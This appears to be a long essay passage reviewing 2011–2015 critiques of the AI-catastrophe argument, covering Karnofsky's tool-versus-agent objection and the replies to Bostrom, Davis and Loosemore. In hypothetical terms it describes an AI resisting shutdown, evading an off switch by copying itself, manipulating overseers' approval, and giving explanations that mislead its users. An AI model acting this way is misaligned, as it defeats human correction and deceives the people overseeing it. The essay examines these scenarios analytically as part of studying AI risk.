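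Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, went back to Goertzel in April 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses whether the future would contain many separate AIs competing for resources. Both thought this unlikely, but Muehlhauser said that the case for instrumental convergence had never required it. He was right, since more computing power would help the chess-playing robot play better even if no other AI competed with it for resources.

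Muehlhauser exchanged letters with Wang during the same month. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang 2012), they disagreed about what intelligence is. Wang defined it as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. He argued that an adaptive system constantly derives new goals from its experience. These goals do not follow logically from the ones its designers gave it, and the original goals may not remain dominant. He concluded that an AI's character would depend mostly on its education, and that nobody could work out how to educate it before knowing how it worked.

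Muehlhauser replied that only the AI's instrumental goals would change in this way, citing Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals. This doesn't answer Wang, because an agent can protect its final goals only if some of them stay fixed long enough to be worth protecting, and Wang had denied that adaptive systems were like that. Muehlhauser also said that his own definition of intelligence, the ability to use resources efficiently to achieve goals, covered Wang's systems as a special case. Like Omohundro's definition, this one builds premise 5 into the meaning of the word. Wang answered that it covered too many different designs to support any useful conclusion about all of them.

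Wang's objection targets a premise, rests on expertise and had not received an answer. Whether it would make catastrophe less likely is harder to say. It weakens the prediction that an AI will cling to a bad goal, but it also makes a good goal harder to keep. One LessWrong reader thought that if building an AI was like raising a child, with much more uncertainty about the result, then it sounded like a terrible thing to attempt. Another replied that children on average grow up to be average people and seldom turn into Genghis Khan. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. The objection is stronger against Muehlhauser's recommendation that safety research should come first, because Wang had given a reason to think that the two kinds of research could not be separated. (Today's language models owe their dispositions mostly to training, which is closer to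 what Wang described than to an AI with a final goal written into its program.)

Wang was one of the best-qualified critics the institute ever talked to, but he also acknowledged that his field had put little effort into the subject. He said AGI researchers had ignored Yudkowsky's proposals because "people have not bothered to criticize" them. He said he hadn't been able to get hold of Bostrom's paper, the main text, so he guessed at its assumptions, and he had no time to review another paper that Muehlhauser had sent him. After two weeks he suggested that trying to persuade each other was not an efficient use of their time.

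### What the community thought it had to answer

Muehlhauser had earlier begun cataloguing objections. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, which he posted as lukeprog (2011), listed thirteen, each with a short response. Seven came from one magazine feature in which technology figures commented briefly on the singularity. T. J. Rodgers, for example, compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life, which he said we would have seen by now if it were there. Muehlhauser replied only "Not true." Jeff Hawkins said that no machine would wake up and decide to enslave its creators, a scenario that was not part of any serious version of the argument. John Casti expected humans and machines to coexist peacefully unless their interests began to conflict, and a reader called this "a pretty huge 'unless'".

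A few entries on the list were much better, including Hanson's argument that no small set of insights would make minds vastly better and a LessWrong member's complaint that the case had too much theory and too little evidence. Muehlhauser partly conceded the complaint, writing that the existing papers were old and incomplete and that even those in preparation would not be enough.

Readers disliked the selection. One asked where the good opposing arguments were, because "these are all terrible". Another objected to the format because it gave the impression that Muehlhauser would not list a criticism until he had a response to it. Armstrong joked that the title should have been "Criticisms of Criticisms of intelligence explosion". Kruel said his own objections were better than those of the technology figures, and Muehlhauser agreed. So in 2011 members of the community knew the critics they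 quoted were weak, and several asked for better ones.

A reader called antigonus asked in the comments how difficult it is for a mind with an IQ of *x* to build a mind with an IQ of *y*, and called this difficulty *f*(*x*, *y*). Everyone agrees that a cleverer designer finds the same task easier, so *f* falls as *x* rises and *y* stays the same. But an intelligence explosion requires *f*(*x*, *x* + 1) to fall as *x* rises, so that each new mind has an easier time building a smarter one than its designer had. An AI with an IQ of 180 may be far better than we are at building one with an IQ of 190, and still take longer to do it than we took to build the first. The commenter had seen little evidence for the second claim, and said that people, including Bostrom, confused it with the first "shockingly often".

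This is a clearer statement of the proportionality thesis than any of the academics Chalmers answered gave, and it passes all four tests. Muehlhauser listed "Diminishing returns from intelligence amplification" at the bottom of his page, under "To be added", without a response.

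## Holden Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Holden Karnofsky, the critic Armstrong relied on in 2013, was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, not an academic or an AI researcher. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute. On GiveWell's blog in 2010, he had already written that AI carried enormous risks as well as enormous potential benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but he didn't think the institute was a good place to give money.

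Over the next two years Karnofsky studied the case far more thoroughly than Kruel's respondents had. He read most of the Sequences and the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, and talked at length with the institute's supporters, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. The argument had seemed to him to skip important steps ever since he first heard it, but for a long time he thought he might be misunderstanding it. By May 2012 he no longer thought so, and in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* he told LessWrong readers why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Kruel had commented on a draft, as had Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

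### The three objections

Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute builds a vastly intelligent AI, writes a formal argument that its goals are friendly, has a hundred of the world's best-qualified people check the argument, and switches the machine on. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. The programmers might formalise their values wrongly, or formalise them correctly and find that the values themselves lead to a terrible outcome. The AI might also have a faulty model of the world, and the fault might not show until the AI had already changed a great deal. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, who had pointed out that cryptographers still publish faulty proofs of security after decades of practice. Karnofsky's underlying intuition was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results. He admitted that he had no tight argument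 for the 90 per cent figure.

This is a good reason to doubt the institute's remedy, but it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. If even the most careful team would probably fail, a careless one is unlikely to do better. The point therefore fails the second test as an objection to the risk argument, unless people could build a safer kind of AI instead, as Karnofsky thought they could.

His example was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user is free to ignore it. In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent share their first step:

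1. Calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D.

They differ in the second:

- A tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the best action, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions score well.
- An agent carries out the best action.

In most software, programmers can separate the step that calculates the best action from the step that uses the result, so they can choose whether the program carries out the action or only reports it to the user. Karnofsky called the reporting kind a tool. Because a tool isn't instructed to maximise anything in the world, he thought it was a category error to say that it wants something, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user. He believed tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, because practically all existing software could run that way. A very capable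 tool might also help researchers design a safe agent, since they could inspect its predictions and test a proposed goal before giving it to a machine that acts.

He was especially bothered that the institute had published almost nothing on this possibility. People had often referred him to Omohundro's 2008 paper, but he noticed that it defined AI as having goals, which was the premise he was disputing. A 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did discuss "oracle AI", a machine that only answers questions, but Karnofsky read them as describing an agent locked in a box. The closest thing to a reply was a post in which Yudkowsky argued that even a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague. Google Maps also has to search for good answers, and it does so without goals of that kind.

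Karnofsky had heard three defences of the institute's focus on agents rather than tools. Some people told him that advanced AI would come from a program rewriting itself, which would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop. Others worried that a tool would take dangerous actions to gather data. Karnofsky's proposed tool worked from fixed data, and he said that one needing more could explain what it needed and why. The last defence was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before competitors did. Karnofsky didn't deny this, but he thought anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's theory of friendliness, so the right precaution would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

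His remaining objection was that the institute's scenario was much more specific than it looked. It depended on a sudden jump to general AI, whereas specialised programs were already overtaking people in one area after another. Those programs might change the world so much that any theory of friendliness written in 2012 would be useless by the time anyone needed it. He compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use.

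Karnofsky's next suggestion, which got much less attention, was that friendliness may come built into whatever makes an AI count as intelligent, if developers keep only the systems that do what they want. As far as he knew, the programmers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, could judge its intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. Apple's Siri counted as intelligent if it was helpful. In practice, he wrote, "intelligent" often ends up meaning "prone to take actions that seem all-around 'good' to the programmer". He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

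### The objections he set aside

Karnofsky also listed some doubts that he did not intend to press. He thought it unclear whether advanced AI would come soon enough to matter, whether it would be as powerful as the institute believed, and whether a powerful unfriendly AI would attack people instead of negotiating with them. (Humans are far cleverer than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them in many places, but haven't managed it, and he could imagine people preferring an honest deal with mosquitoes if one were possible.) People had already discussed these doubts a fair amount. Karnofsky wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if they had been the only objections.

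By "strong" he meant that the scenario would be likely enough to justify spending money on it, which is well short of probable. Still, an able, sceptical outsider who had read the material thought that the objections the community was used to answering would not have been enough to defeat its case. Believers were right to be unimpressed by many of their critics. But those objections mainly targeted premises 4 and 7, that sufficiently capable AI will arrive and that it will gain decisive power. If Karnofsky was right that nobody had properly debated whether advanced AI would be an agent, years of successful replies had given almost no support to premise 5.

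The objection about tools is strong by this standard because it addresses a premise the argument uses and had no adequate published answer. Karnofsky had no special training in AI, but knowledge of how ordinary software works is relevant, and the AI researcher William Uther told Kruel much the same thing about his own field. Whether the objection makes catastrophe less likely depends on whether people would be content with tools. It doesn't refute any of the premises, but if it persuades a reader who gives each of the four added premises a 70 per cent probability to halve the figure for premise 5, the chance of catastrophe falls from 24 per cent to 12.

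Karnofsky's suggestion that friendliness might come built in is also strong, though he gave it only a few sentences. It challenges premise 6, that the systems' goals will be wrong, and Ben Garfinkel later developed a fuller version. Its weakness is that a system can seem good to its programmers during development and behave differently later, as Yudkowsky had told Hanson in 2008.

### The institute's replies

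Muehlhauser read a draft before publication, and Karnofsky printed his comment at the top. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing", and he put the objection about tools in the second group. This was an unusually frank concession from the head of an organisation to a critic who was advising donors not to give to it. He had therefore judged the objection wrong before the institute had published a clear argument against it. He may well have had good reasons, since members of the institute worked out a great deal in conversation, but nobody outside those conversations could check them.

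Yudkowsky answered the objection about tools in a post of June 2012. A month later, Muehlhauser (2012) replied to the whole critique in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, which summarised Yudkowsky's main points. The first was that a tool would need the same kind of safety expert as an agent, because both have to build a model of the world and a tool has to find its user inside that model. Yudkowsky compared denying this to supposing that somebody who uses machine learning to increase sales of oranges couldn't do the same for bananas. His second point was that tools have hidden dangers of their own.

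Commenters on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described some ways a tool AI could be dangerous. A tool might print a long and complicated plan, and its users might follow it without understanding what it would do. An AI that picks whichever forecast is most likely to prove correct could also favour forecasts that come true because people believe them, much as a prediction that a bank will fail can make it fail. One commenter proposed having the AI work out each answer as though it were about to hand over a blank page. Another, who claimed some expertise in the field, thought the problem would arise only if somebody designed the system in a particular way. Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't mean to deny all difference in safety between tools and agents, only that getting the mathematics right for a tool wasn't much easier.

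These replies weaken Karnofsky's claim that tools would be far safer, but they don't show that advanced AI must be an agent. Muehlhauser relied mostly on incentives for that. He argued that agents are powerful, so even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. In an example from the comments, a program that advises a stock trader will lose to programs that trade by themselves in milliseconds. The argument from incentives was the best answer to Karnofsky, and it required no theory about what intelligence must be like.

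Yudkowsky also complained that Karnofsky lacked perspective, because different people considered different things the obvious solution. Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge humans with AI, while Goertzel, Hall and Hibbard each had their own proposals. The leading AI textbook discussed the risk for three and a half pages without mentioning tools as an obvious solution. A small institute couldn't answer everybody in advance, but Karnofsky's suggestion deserved an answer more than most because it described how most software already worked. He had also noticed that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, seemed to picture something similar in the comments on Yudkowsky's earlier post about question-answering AI.

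Muehlhauser answered the charge that the scenario was too specific by restating the case without a fast takeoff. He argued that machines will eventually perform most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what we like, and that people can do things now to improve the odds. He added that the world might already have enough computers to run ten billion copies of the first general AI as soon as somebody wrote the software, so machines could become dominant quickly even without an intelligence explosion. This version is more convincing because it makes fewer assumptions. It supports studying the problem, but the claim that machines "won't necessarily" do what we like is too weak to show that a catastrophe is probable.

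Muehlhauser thought Karnofsky was mainly worried that early research would become obsolete, and replied that the institute's experts would work out which research was likely to stay relevant. He didn't mention Watson or Siri, or the idea that developers might select for friendliness without trying to. His point-by-point reply therefore left one of the critique's better objections unanswered, even though he was conscientious and had two months to write it.

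### Whose fault was the lack of good critics?

Yudkowsky first responded warmly, thanking Karnofsky and writing that the post had a place in his heart beside the debate with Hanson, as "the second attempt to mount informed criticism" of the institute. Wei Dai thought this sent the wrong signal. Karnofsky had just accused the institute of being too selective about whose feedback it took seriously, and readers could take Yudkowsky to mean that only two critics in its history had deserved attention. When someone defended Yudkowsky by saying criticisms of the institute were usually dumb, Wei Dai replied that he could accept "usually" but found "all except two" inexcusable.

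Wei Dai had a personal reason to object to the claim that the institute had received only two informed critiques, because Karnofsky had quoted one of his comments. LessWrong members had also discussed the safety of tools and oracles many times, and others had questioned whether the institute's training in rationality worked. After somebody challenged the doubters to link to informed criticism, Wei Dai called the exchange "a bit exasperating". He wrote that if there really had been only two informed critiques, LessWrong was a massive failure and the institute ought to abandon it. Another commenter objected to defining "informed criticism" so narrowly that almost nobody qualified. Much criticism never mentioned the institute by name, and some of it came up only in talks or in brief answers to questions.

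Nick Beckstead, who had also reviewed Karnofsky's draft, accepted that many critics were inarticulate and often wrong. But he thought the institute should conclude from its lack of great critics that "we need to work on our arguments and their presentation", and be slower to conclude that something was wrong with the rest of the world. The institute's views were hard to find in a clear and complete form, which made good objections hard to write. Muehlhauser said he very much agreed. Karnofsky had made the same point more harshly, saying that the institute tended to attribute disagreement to other people's inferior rationality when it could have treated it as a reason to re-examine its arguments.

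Whichever of them was right, the failed objections were weak evidence that the argument is sound. Suppose there had been two informed critiques, each with an even chance of exposing a flaw and, as before, a 5 per cent chance of a false success. The failure of both would multiply the odds that the argument is sound by about 3.6, far less than the factor of 13 in the example based on Armstrong's percentages. If Wei Dai was right, there had been more informed critics, but the people judging them had not noticed or had not counted them. Those critics then had a low chance of exposing a flaw for a reason unrelated to their ability. Somebody who followed the institute's work closely told Wei Dai that Yudkowsky read very few of the relevant discussions on LessWrong.

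The same thread contains a small example of how criticism can go unspoken. Yudkowsky misremembered whether he had removed a controversial post some years earlier. One reader clearly remembered that he had, but "chickened out" of telling him. Wei Dai produced the quotation, and Yudkowsky withdrew his statement and thanked him. Wei Dai was disconcerted that anybody would be afraid to correct Yudkowsky on a matter of fact. Yudkowsky answered that his brain did not want to accept how much harder his words could now hit people. Another commenter had turned down an invitation to become a research associate of the institute, partly because accepting would have made it harder to speak up for or against it.

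Karnofsky's critique became the highest-rated post in LessWrong's history, and Muehlhauser said he would laugh harder than ever at anyone who called the site a cult that suppressed dissent. The votes show that members would applaud a well-written attack on their favourite charity, but not that many of them changed their minds about AI. One reader thought the critique mostly collected points that had been "bubbling beneath the surface" for a long time, and doubted that it had persuaded people of anything new. Part of its appeal was also unrelated to the risk argument. Much of it concerned the institute's management, including a theft of about $118,000, and long stretches of the discussion were about a book called *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, bookkeeping and salaries.

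### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised reply, and one commenter predicted that the institute could satisfy him on all three objections in fewer. But in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he was still asking Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky whether the institute's mathematical work was likely to directly affect how AI turned out. Three months later, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), he said he cared about global catastrophic risks in general and did not see a very sharp line between those and threats to humanity's existence.

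In September 2016, Karnofsky published an essay called "Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About". One of the three was the importance of risks from advanced AI. He explained that he had originally guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned but weren't bothering to give them. The difference between tools and agents had seemed to him a good candidate for one such reason. After getting to know researchers in the field and seeing how they and others received Bostrom's 2014 book, he came to think that they had no such reason.

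This resembles Armstrong's inference, but Karnofsky had better grounds for it because he checked whether the experts had an unpublished refutation, rather than counting their silence as a failed attack. Learning that they had no good reason to dismiss the danger removed a reason for confidence that AI was safe, but it did not show that AI was dangerous. The experts may not have examined the danger closely. His discovery also shows that his scepticism in 2012 had rested partly on expertise he assumed other people had. Wei Dai had wondered at the time why Karnofsky was so confident in some of his own original ideas, including tool AI.

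Karnofsky, the best-received critic of the period, ended up closer to the believers. This was not a clear victory for their original argument, because he had thought the risks enormous since 2010 and mainly changed how much priority he gave them. The written replies of 2012 had not been enough to persuade him. His shift also doesn't show that his objection about tools failed. Armstrong treated the critique as a failed one in 2013, only a year after Muehlhauser admitted that the institute had never clearly answered the objection.

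The community responded well to Karnofsky in many respects. It praised him, published long replies and improved its arguments, particularly by making them less dependent on a fast takeoff. But improving the arguments was different from reconsidering how much confidence they deserved. Muehlhauser concluded that the objection about tools "doesn't work", and did not consider how much it should lower the probability of catastrophe if it partly succeeded.

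Karnofsky later wrote a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. One critique, *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's most important century*, complains that people hold sceptics of AI risk to a higher standard of clarity than the arguments the sceptics are criticising. Karnofsky had made a similar complaint in 2012, when he said the institute's case was too vague for anybody to write a tight rebuttal.

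### Tools that became agents

Karnofsky's picture of AI as a tool was fairly accurate for some years. The chatbots that became popular from late 2022 displayed text that people could use or ignore, and nobody had written a utility function into them. On this point he did better than the institute, which he had criticised for assuming that a central utility function would drive any general AI.

Developers turned language models from tools into agents by connecting them to software that carries out the commands a model writes and shows it the results, so that it can choose the next command. By 2026 models widely worked as agents, writing and running programs and completing long tasks with little supervision. Karnofsky had been right that programmers can often separate choosing an action from carrying it out, but this makes it just as easy to turn a tool into an agent as an agent into a tool.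 A commenter had said so in 2012, and Tallinn had made a similar point in his conversation with Karnofsky, using the example of a simple program that repeatedly asks a question-answering AI what to send over the Internet next in order to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* foresaw the ordinary way that tools would become agents. Whenever one of his programs answered a question reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible so that it would stop bothering him. The leading companies all later built agents and sold them as products because customers wanted the work done, whereas Muehlhauser had pictured six careful teams and a reckless seventh. Karnofsky had expected people to drop particular steps of human review once experience showed that this was safe, though he was thinking mainly of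 how a tool would collect data.

Karnofsky's expectation that a tool's reasoning would be open to inspection has held up less well. Google Maps can show the score it calculates for each route, but a language model has no such list of actions and scores for its developers to print out. It can explain its answer, but the explanation is more text from the same model and may not match the computation that produced the answer. A system that only displays text can therefore still mislead its user.

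Premise 5 is therefore more plausible than it looked to a careful reader of Karnofsky in 2012, since one can no longer argue that developers will be content with tools. But the premise is also about what the systems pursue. An agent that completes a user's task and then stops isn't necessarily choosing its actions across many situations to bring about some outcome of its own. Whether agents trained from language models acquire lasting goals, like that of Omohundro's chess robot, depends on their training and can't be determined from Karnofsky's two steps or Omohundro's definition.

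## The public response to Superintelligence, 2014 and 2015

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, gave critics a single book to attack, which Karnofsky did not have in 2012. It also brought the argument about AI risk to people who had never heard of LessWrong. Stephen Hawking, two other physicists and the AI researcher Stuart Russell co-wrote an article about the danger. Elon Musk cited the book in his own warnings, and Bill Gates recommended it.

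This should have raised the detection probability, since more experts now had a usable statement of the argument and a reason to read it. But many of them responded to the headlines instead. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage complained that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas "abound". In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), MIRI called the public debate a referendum on people's associations with the word "AI".

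### Brooks and Searle on evil machines

Rodney Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory, and his company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he told everybody to relax. Deep learning could label pictures of cats, he wrote, but it gave a machine no idea what a cat is and no goals of its own. A Roomba can't tell a person from any other obstacle. Brooks thought a malevolent AI would need to understand the world directly, handle objects better than people do and understand humans well enough to outwit them, and that this would most likely take centuries. With spectacular luck, he wrote, we might have AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years.

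This is mainly an objection to premise 4, that people will build sufficiently capable systems, and Bostrom's argument didn't require them to do it soon. He thought AI experts were too confident of early dates, and that a 10 per cent chance of still having no human-level machine by 2075 or even 2100 seemed too low. Brooks had cited Kaj Sotala's study of 95 past forecasts as evidence that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. Sotala gave the best reply, which was that if nobody knows, nobody should be confident that it is centuries away.

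Brooks's remark that deep learning provides no goals was a better objection because it bears on premise 5, but he used it only to argue that malevolent AI was distant. His forecast has held up poorly. Twelve years later, deep learning systems can explain how cats differ from dogs and salamanders, and they carry out long tasks as agents.

The philosopher John Searle reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in October 2014. His review drew on a view he had argued for decades, that running a program can't produce a mind. Computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", he wrote, so they can't have the real malice that a machine uprising would require. In his view, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess.

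None of the premises requires malice or consciousness. Premise 5 requires only a system that chooses its actions for the sake of some outcome, as Deep Blue did when playing chess. Searle also did not mention two passages in which Bostrom had already addressed the point. Bostrom called his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning conscious experiences, and in a footnote that named Searle, he wrote that the question of true intentionality seemed irrelevant to the book's concerns.

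Bill Hibbard gave the shortest good reply to Searle in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), arguing that the danger lies in what a machine does. Hibbard had been disputing Yudkowsky's views since 2006, so he wasn't simply defending his own side. MIRI added the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of defective but not malicious code. Like Dennett, Searle was a very able philosopher who wrote mostly about his own subject, so his failure to refute Bostrom tells us little.

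### Mars and the Edge answers

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His objection was also about timing, and it is more reasonable than it sounds. Ng was allowing that the problem might one day be real, but questioning whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. The answer depends on how long the safety work will take as well as on when AI will arrive. MIRI had argued that learning AI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AI was 250 years away.

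The same year, the website Edge.org used its annual question to ask scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. The psychologist Steven Pinker answered that "AI dystopias" project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that natural selection gave some male primates a desire to dominate but engineers need not give it to machines, and he wondered why nobody imagined AI developing "along female lines".

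Pinker wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is close to the orthogonality thesis, but he left out instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off without wanting to dominate anybody. Pinker's objection works against a film in which robots come to resent their masters, but Bostrom had already answered it in *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that a machine calculating the digits of pi would often have reason to gather resources and remove threats.

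Another contributor, whose answer appears in a collection by the Future of Life Institute, divided future machines by the commands people give them. A machine told to pull broken widgets off a conveyor belt would be useful and dull, while one told to "survive, reproduce, and improve" would leave humans very little time. This view is more careful than Pinker's but has the same gap. If Omohundro was right, a capable enough widget machine would also have a reason to survive, because it couldn't pull widgets if someone scrapped it.

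Brooks (2015) made a more useful point in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. He called "think" and "intelligence" suitcase words, into which people pack many meanings. A critic could use this against Bostrom's argument by asking which of those meanings it depended on, and Ernest Davis had already begun to do so.

### Ernest Davis

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had plainly read the book. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, called its opening chapters the best survey of their subject he had seen, and he thanked Luke Muehlhauser, among others, for feedback. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the review in 2015. He attributed four assumptions to Bostrom and rejected all of them:

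1. Intelligence is a single quantity that can grow almost without limit.
2. A large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power.
3. A sufficiently intelligent machine would be practically omnipotent.
4. Building an intelligent machine is more or less easy, but making it ethical is very hard.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by MIRI in February 2015, called Davis's review "one of the more substantive critiques" of MIRI's core assumptions, but said that Bostrom's claims were all weaker than the ones Davis attacked. For example, Bostrom had never called building an intelligent machine easy, and he had said that his equations for the growth of intelligence were only illustrations. Davis had expected that last defence. He wrote that Bostrom would call treating intelligence as a single quantity a simplification, but that the argument for a fast takeoff relied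 too heavily on it.

MIRI's better answer was to use Chalmers's version of the argument, which does without the word "intelligence". This avoids treating intelligence as a single quantity, but leaves the harder question of whether each improvement would make the next one come faster or progress would repeatedly stall. MIRI listed this among five questions still to settle. In 2011, antigonus had asked Muehlhauser nearly the same question. Four years later, MIRI stated it clearly but still gave no strong evidence for the answer it preferred.

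Davis also disputed the second assumption. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. He also said that running faster only saves time, since a slow machine can do anything a fast one can if people are willing to wait.

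MIRI replied to the point about speed by saying that saving time was exactly the worry. A scientist who thought a million times faster than a human could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. But MIRI conceded in a note that if a discovery needs a new particle accelerator, building it may take longer than the thinking. J. Storrs Hall had made much the same point to Kruel.

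MIRI replied to the elephant example that the advantages of computers, such as speed and easy copying, have little in common with the differences between mammals. That is reasonable, but it also weakens the evidence from the human advantage over chimpanzees, another comparison between animals, which MIRI had cited a few paragraphs earlier. Davis's objection to the link between intelligence and power passes all four tests for a strong objection. It targets premise 7, that the systems will gain decisive power, and MIRI's reply only partly answers it.

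Davis spent the most effort on the fourth assumption, which bears on premise 6. Bostrom had argued that instilling ethics would be hard, partly by comparing it with computer vision, another hard problem. Davis replied that anyone who assumes people will build a superintelligence already assumes they will solve vision, and could just as well assume they will solve ethics. He added that a machine able to manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, and he found it hard to see why a machine that understood morality could not be made to follow it.

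He then proposed choosing a group of admirable people who are dead, so that the AI can't influence them, letting it read their biographies, and instructing it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." He intended this as a minimum standard that would rule out killing or enslaving us. He thought it much safer than letting an AI discover a better morality, as Bostrom hoped, because the AI might discover that humans deserve to be replaced.

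MIRI made three replies:

- An AI can understand human morality without adopting it, as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them.
- An AI could become dangerous before anybody had solved ethics. It would need to be good at programming, but not at ethics or even at vision, and engineers can see much more easily whether a machine is improving at vision than whether it is improving at ethics.
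- Davis's instruction has to come either too early or too late. Programmers who write it before the AI is intelligent must define "preference" and "admirable person" in code themselves. If they wait until it can understand the words, they need some other reason to trust it.

The first reply shows that Davis's inference has a gap, but not that the gap is hard to close. The third depended on how people would build AI, and I think Davis's position is now the stronger one in one respect. Language models learned from human writing what Gandhi would have disapproved of while they were still too weak to be very dangerous, and developers can give them instructions like Davis's in plain English without first defining "preference" in code. MIRI's first reply still applies to the separate question of whether the models will keep following such instructions when they are much more capable.

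Davis also suggested an off switch, but a better one than most. He imagined a device hidden inside a robot that the robot could neither find nor block. The device would cut the power or set off a small grenade when it received a signal. This would stop Omohundro's chess robot, but not a program that had copied itself to other computers.

Davis did not dismiss the danger, however. He wrote that something can always go wrong, and that he had no objection to restrictions that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence. A believer who counted him as a sceptic whose objections had failed would have been including someone who would accept a ban. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, posted on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers), called the review refreshing and said that Bostrom's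 side "deserves more intelligent criticism".

### Richard Loosemore

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, objected to the stories that writers at the institute used to show how an AI's goals could go wrong. In one, programmers tell a superintelligence to make humans happy, and it puts everybody on a dopamine drip. In another, which came from Yudkowsky's long dispute with Hibbard, an AI trained to recognise smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that such machines are logically incoherent. His argument runs roughly as follows:

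1. An AI clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its reasoning can go wrong. It would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short.
2. In the stories, the AI concludes that the drip is what its instructions require. Its programmers protest that this is a design error, and it carries on regardless.
3. It could do so only if it treated its own conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
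4. It would then believe both that it makes mistakes and that it doesn't.

He concluded that such an AI would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safer. He thought Omohundro's argument about basic drives failed for the same reason, since only a machine this rigid would pursue efficiency so single-mindedly.

The weak step is the third, because it treats a goal as though it were a belief. A LessWrong reader explained this well in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, using a nanny whose goal is to make human brain chemistry resemble a sample as closely as possible. The nanny can be very humble about its beliefs, including those about brain chemistry, and can correctly believe that its programmers wanted something else. This is consistent with its goal, because that belief gives it a reason to change course only if it cares what they wanted. Bostrom gave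 the same answer in his book a few months after Loosemore's paper. The AI may well understand that we didn't mean this, but its goal is to make us happy rather than to do what we meant.

People behave this way too. Someone can learn that sexual desire evolved because it led to children and keep using contraception without feeling any contradiction. This is awkward for Loosemore, because humans were his main example of minds that take context into account.

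But the reply doesn't answer the whole paper. Yudkowsky had considered adding code that makes the AI check with its programmers, and had worried that the AI might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why an AI that must check before acting would rewire anybody's brain before checking. He is right if the programmers write the check as a rule about the order of actions, but Yudkowsky's worry holds if they tell the AI to maximise their approval. Yudkowsky's example therefore shows only that one way of writing the check is bad.

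Loosemore also made a good point about design. The machine in the stories has an explicit goal statement and calculates which action best satisfies it. He contrasted this with systems whose behaviour emerges from many weak constraints acting together, as in neural networks and, he thought, in people. People were therefore, in his view, existing examples of general intelligence of the second kind, while nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of the first. Today's language models are closer to the second kind, since nobody writes a goal statement into them. An argument about explicit goal statements therefore can't be applied to them directly, though this doesn't make them safe.

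This is a strong objection to premises 5 and 6 as the institute then presented them, but it was easy to miss. Loosemore called his targets the "Gobbling Psychopath" and the "Smiley Tiling Berserker" and claimed to have found a logical contradiction, so readers naturally attacked that claim. In the version he posted on LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he was slightly more cautious, saying that the AI's redesign would "probably" make it safer. He said that most of the comments were constructive, but that his score on the site had fallen by 13 points in a couple of days.

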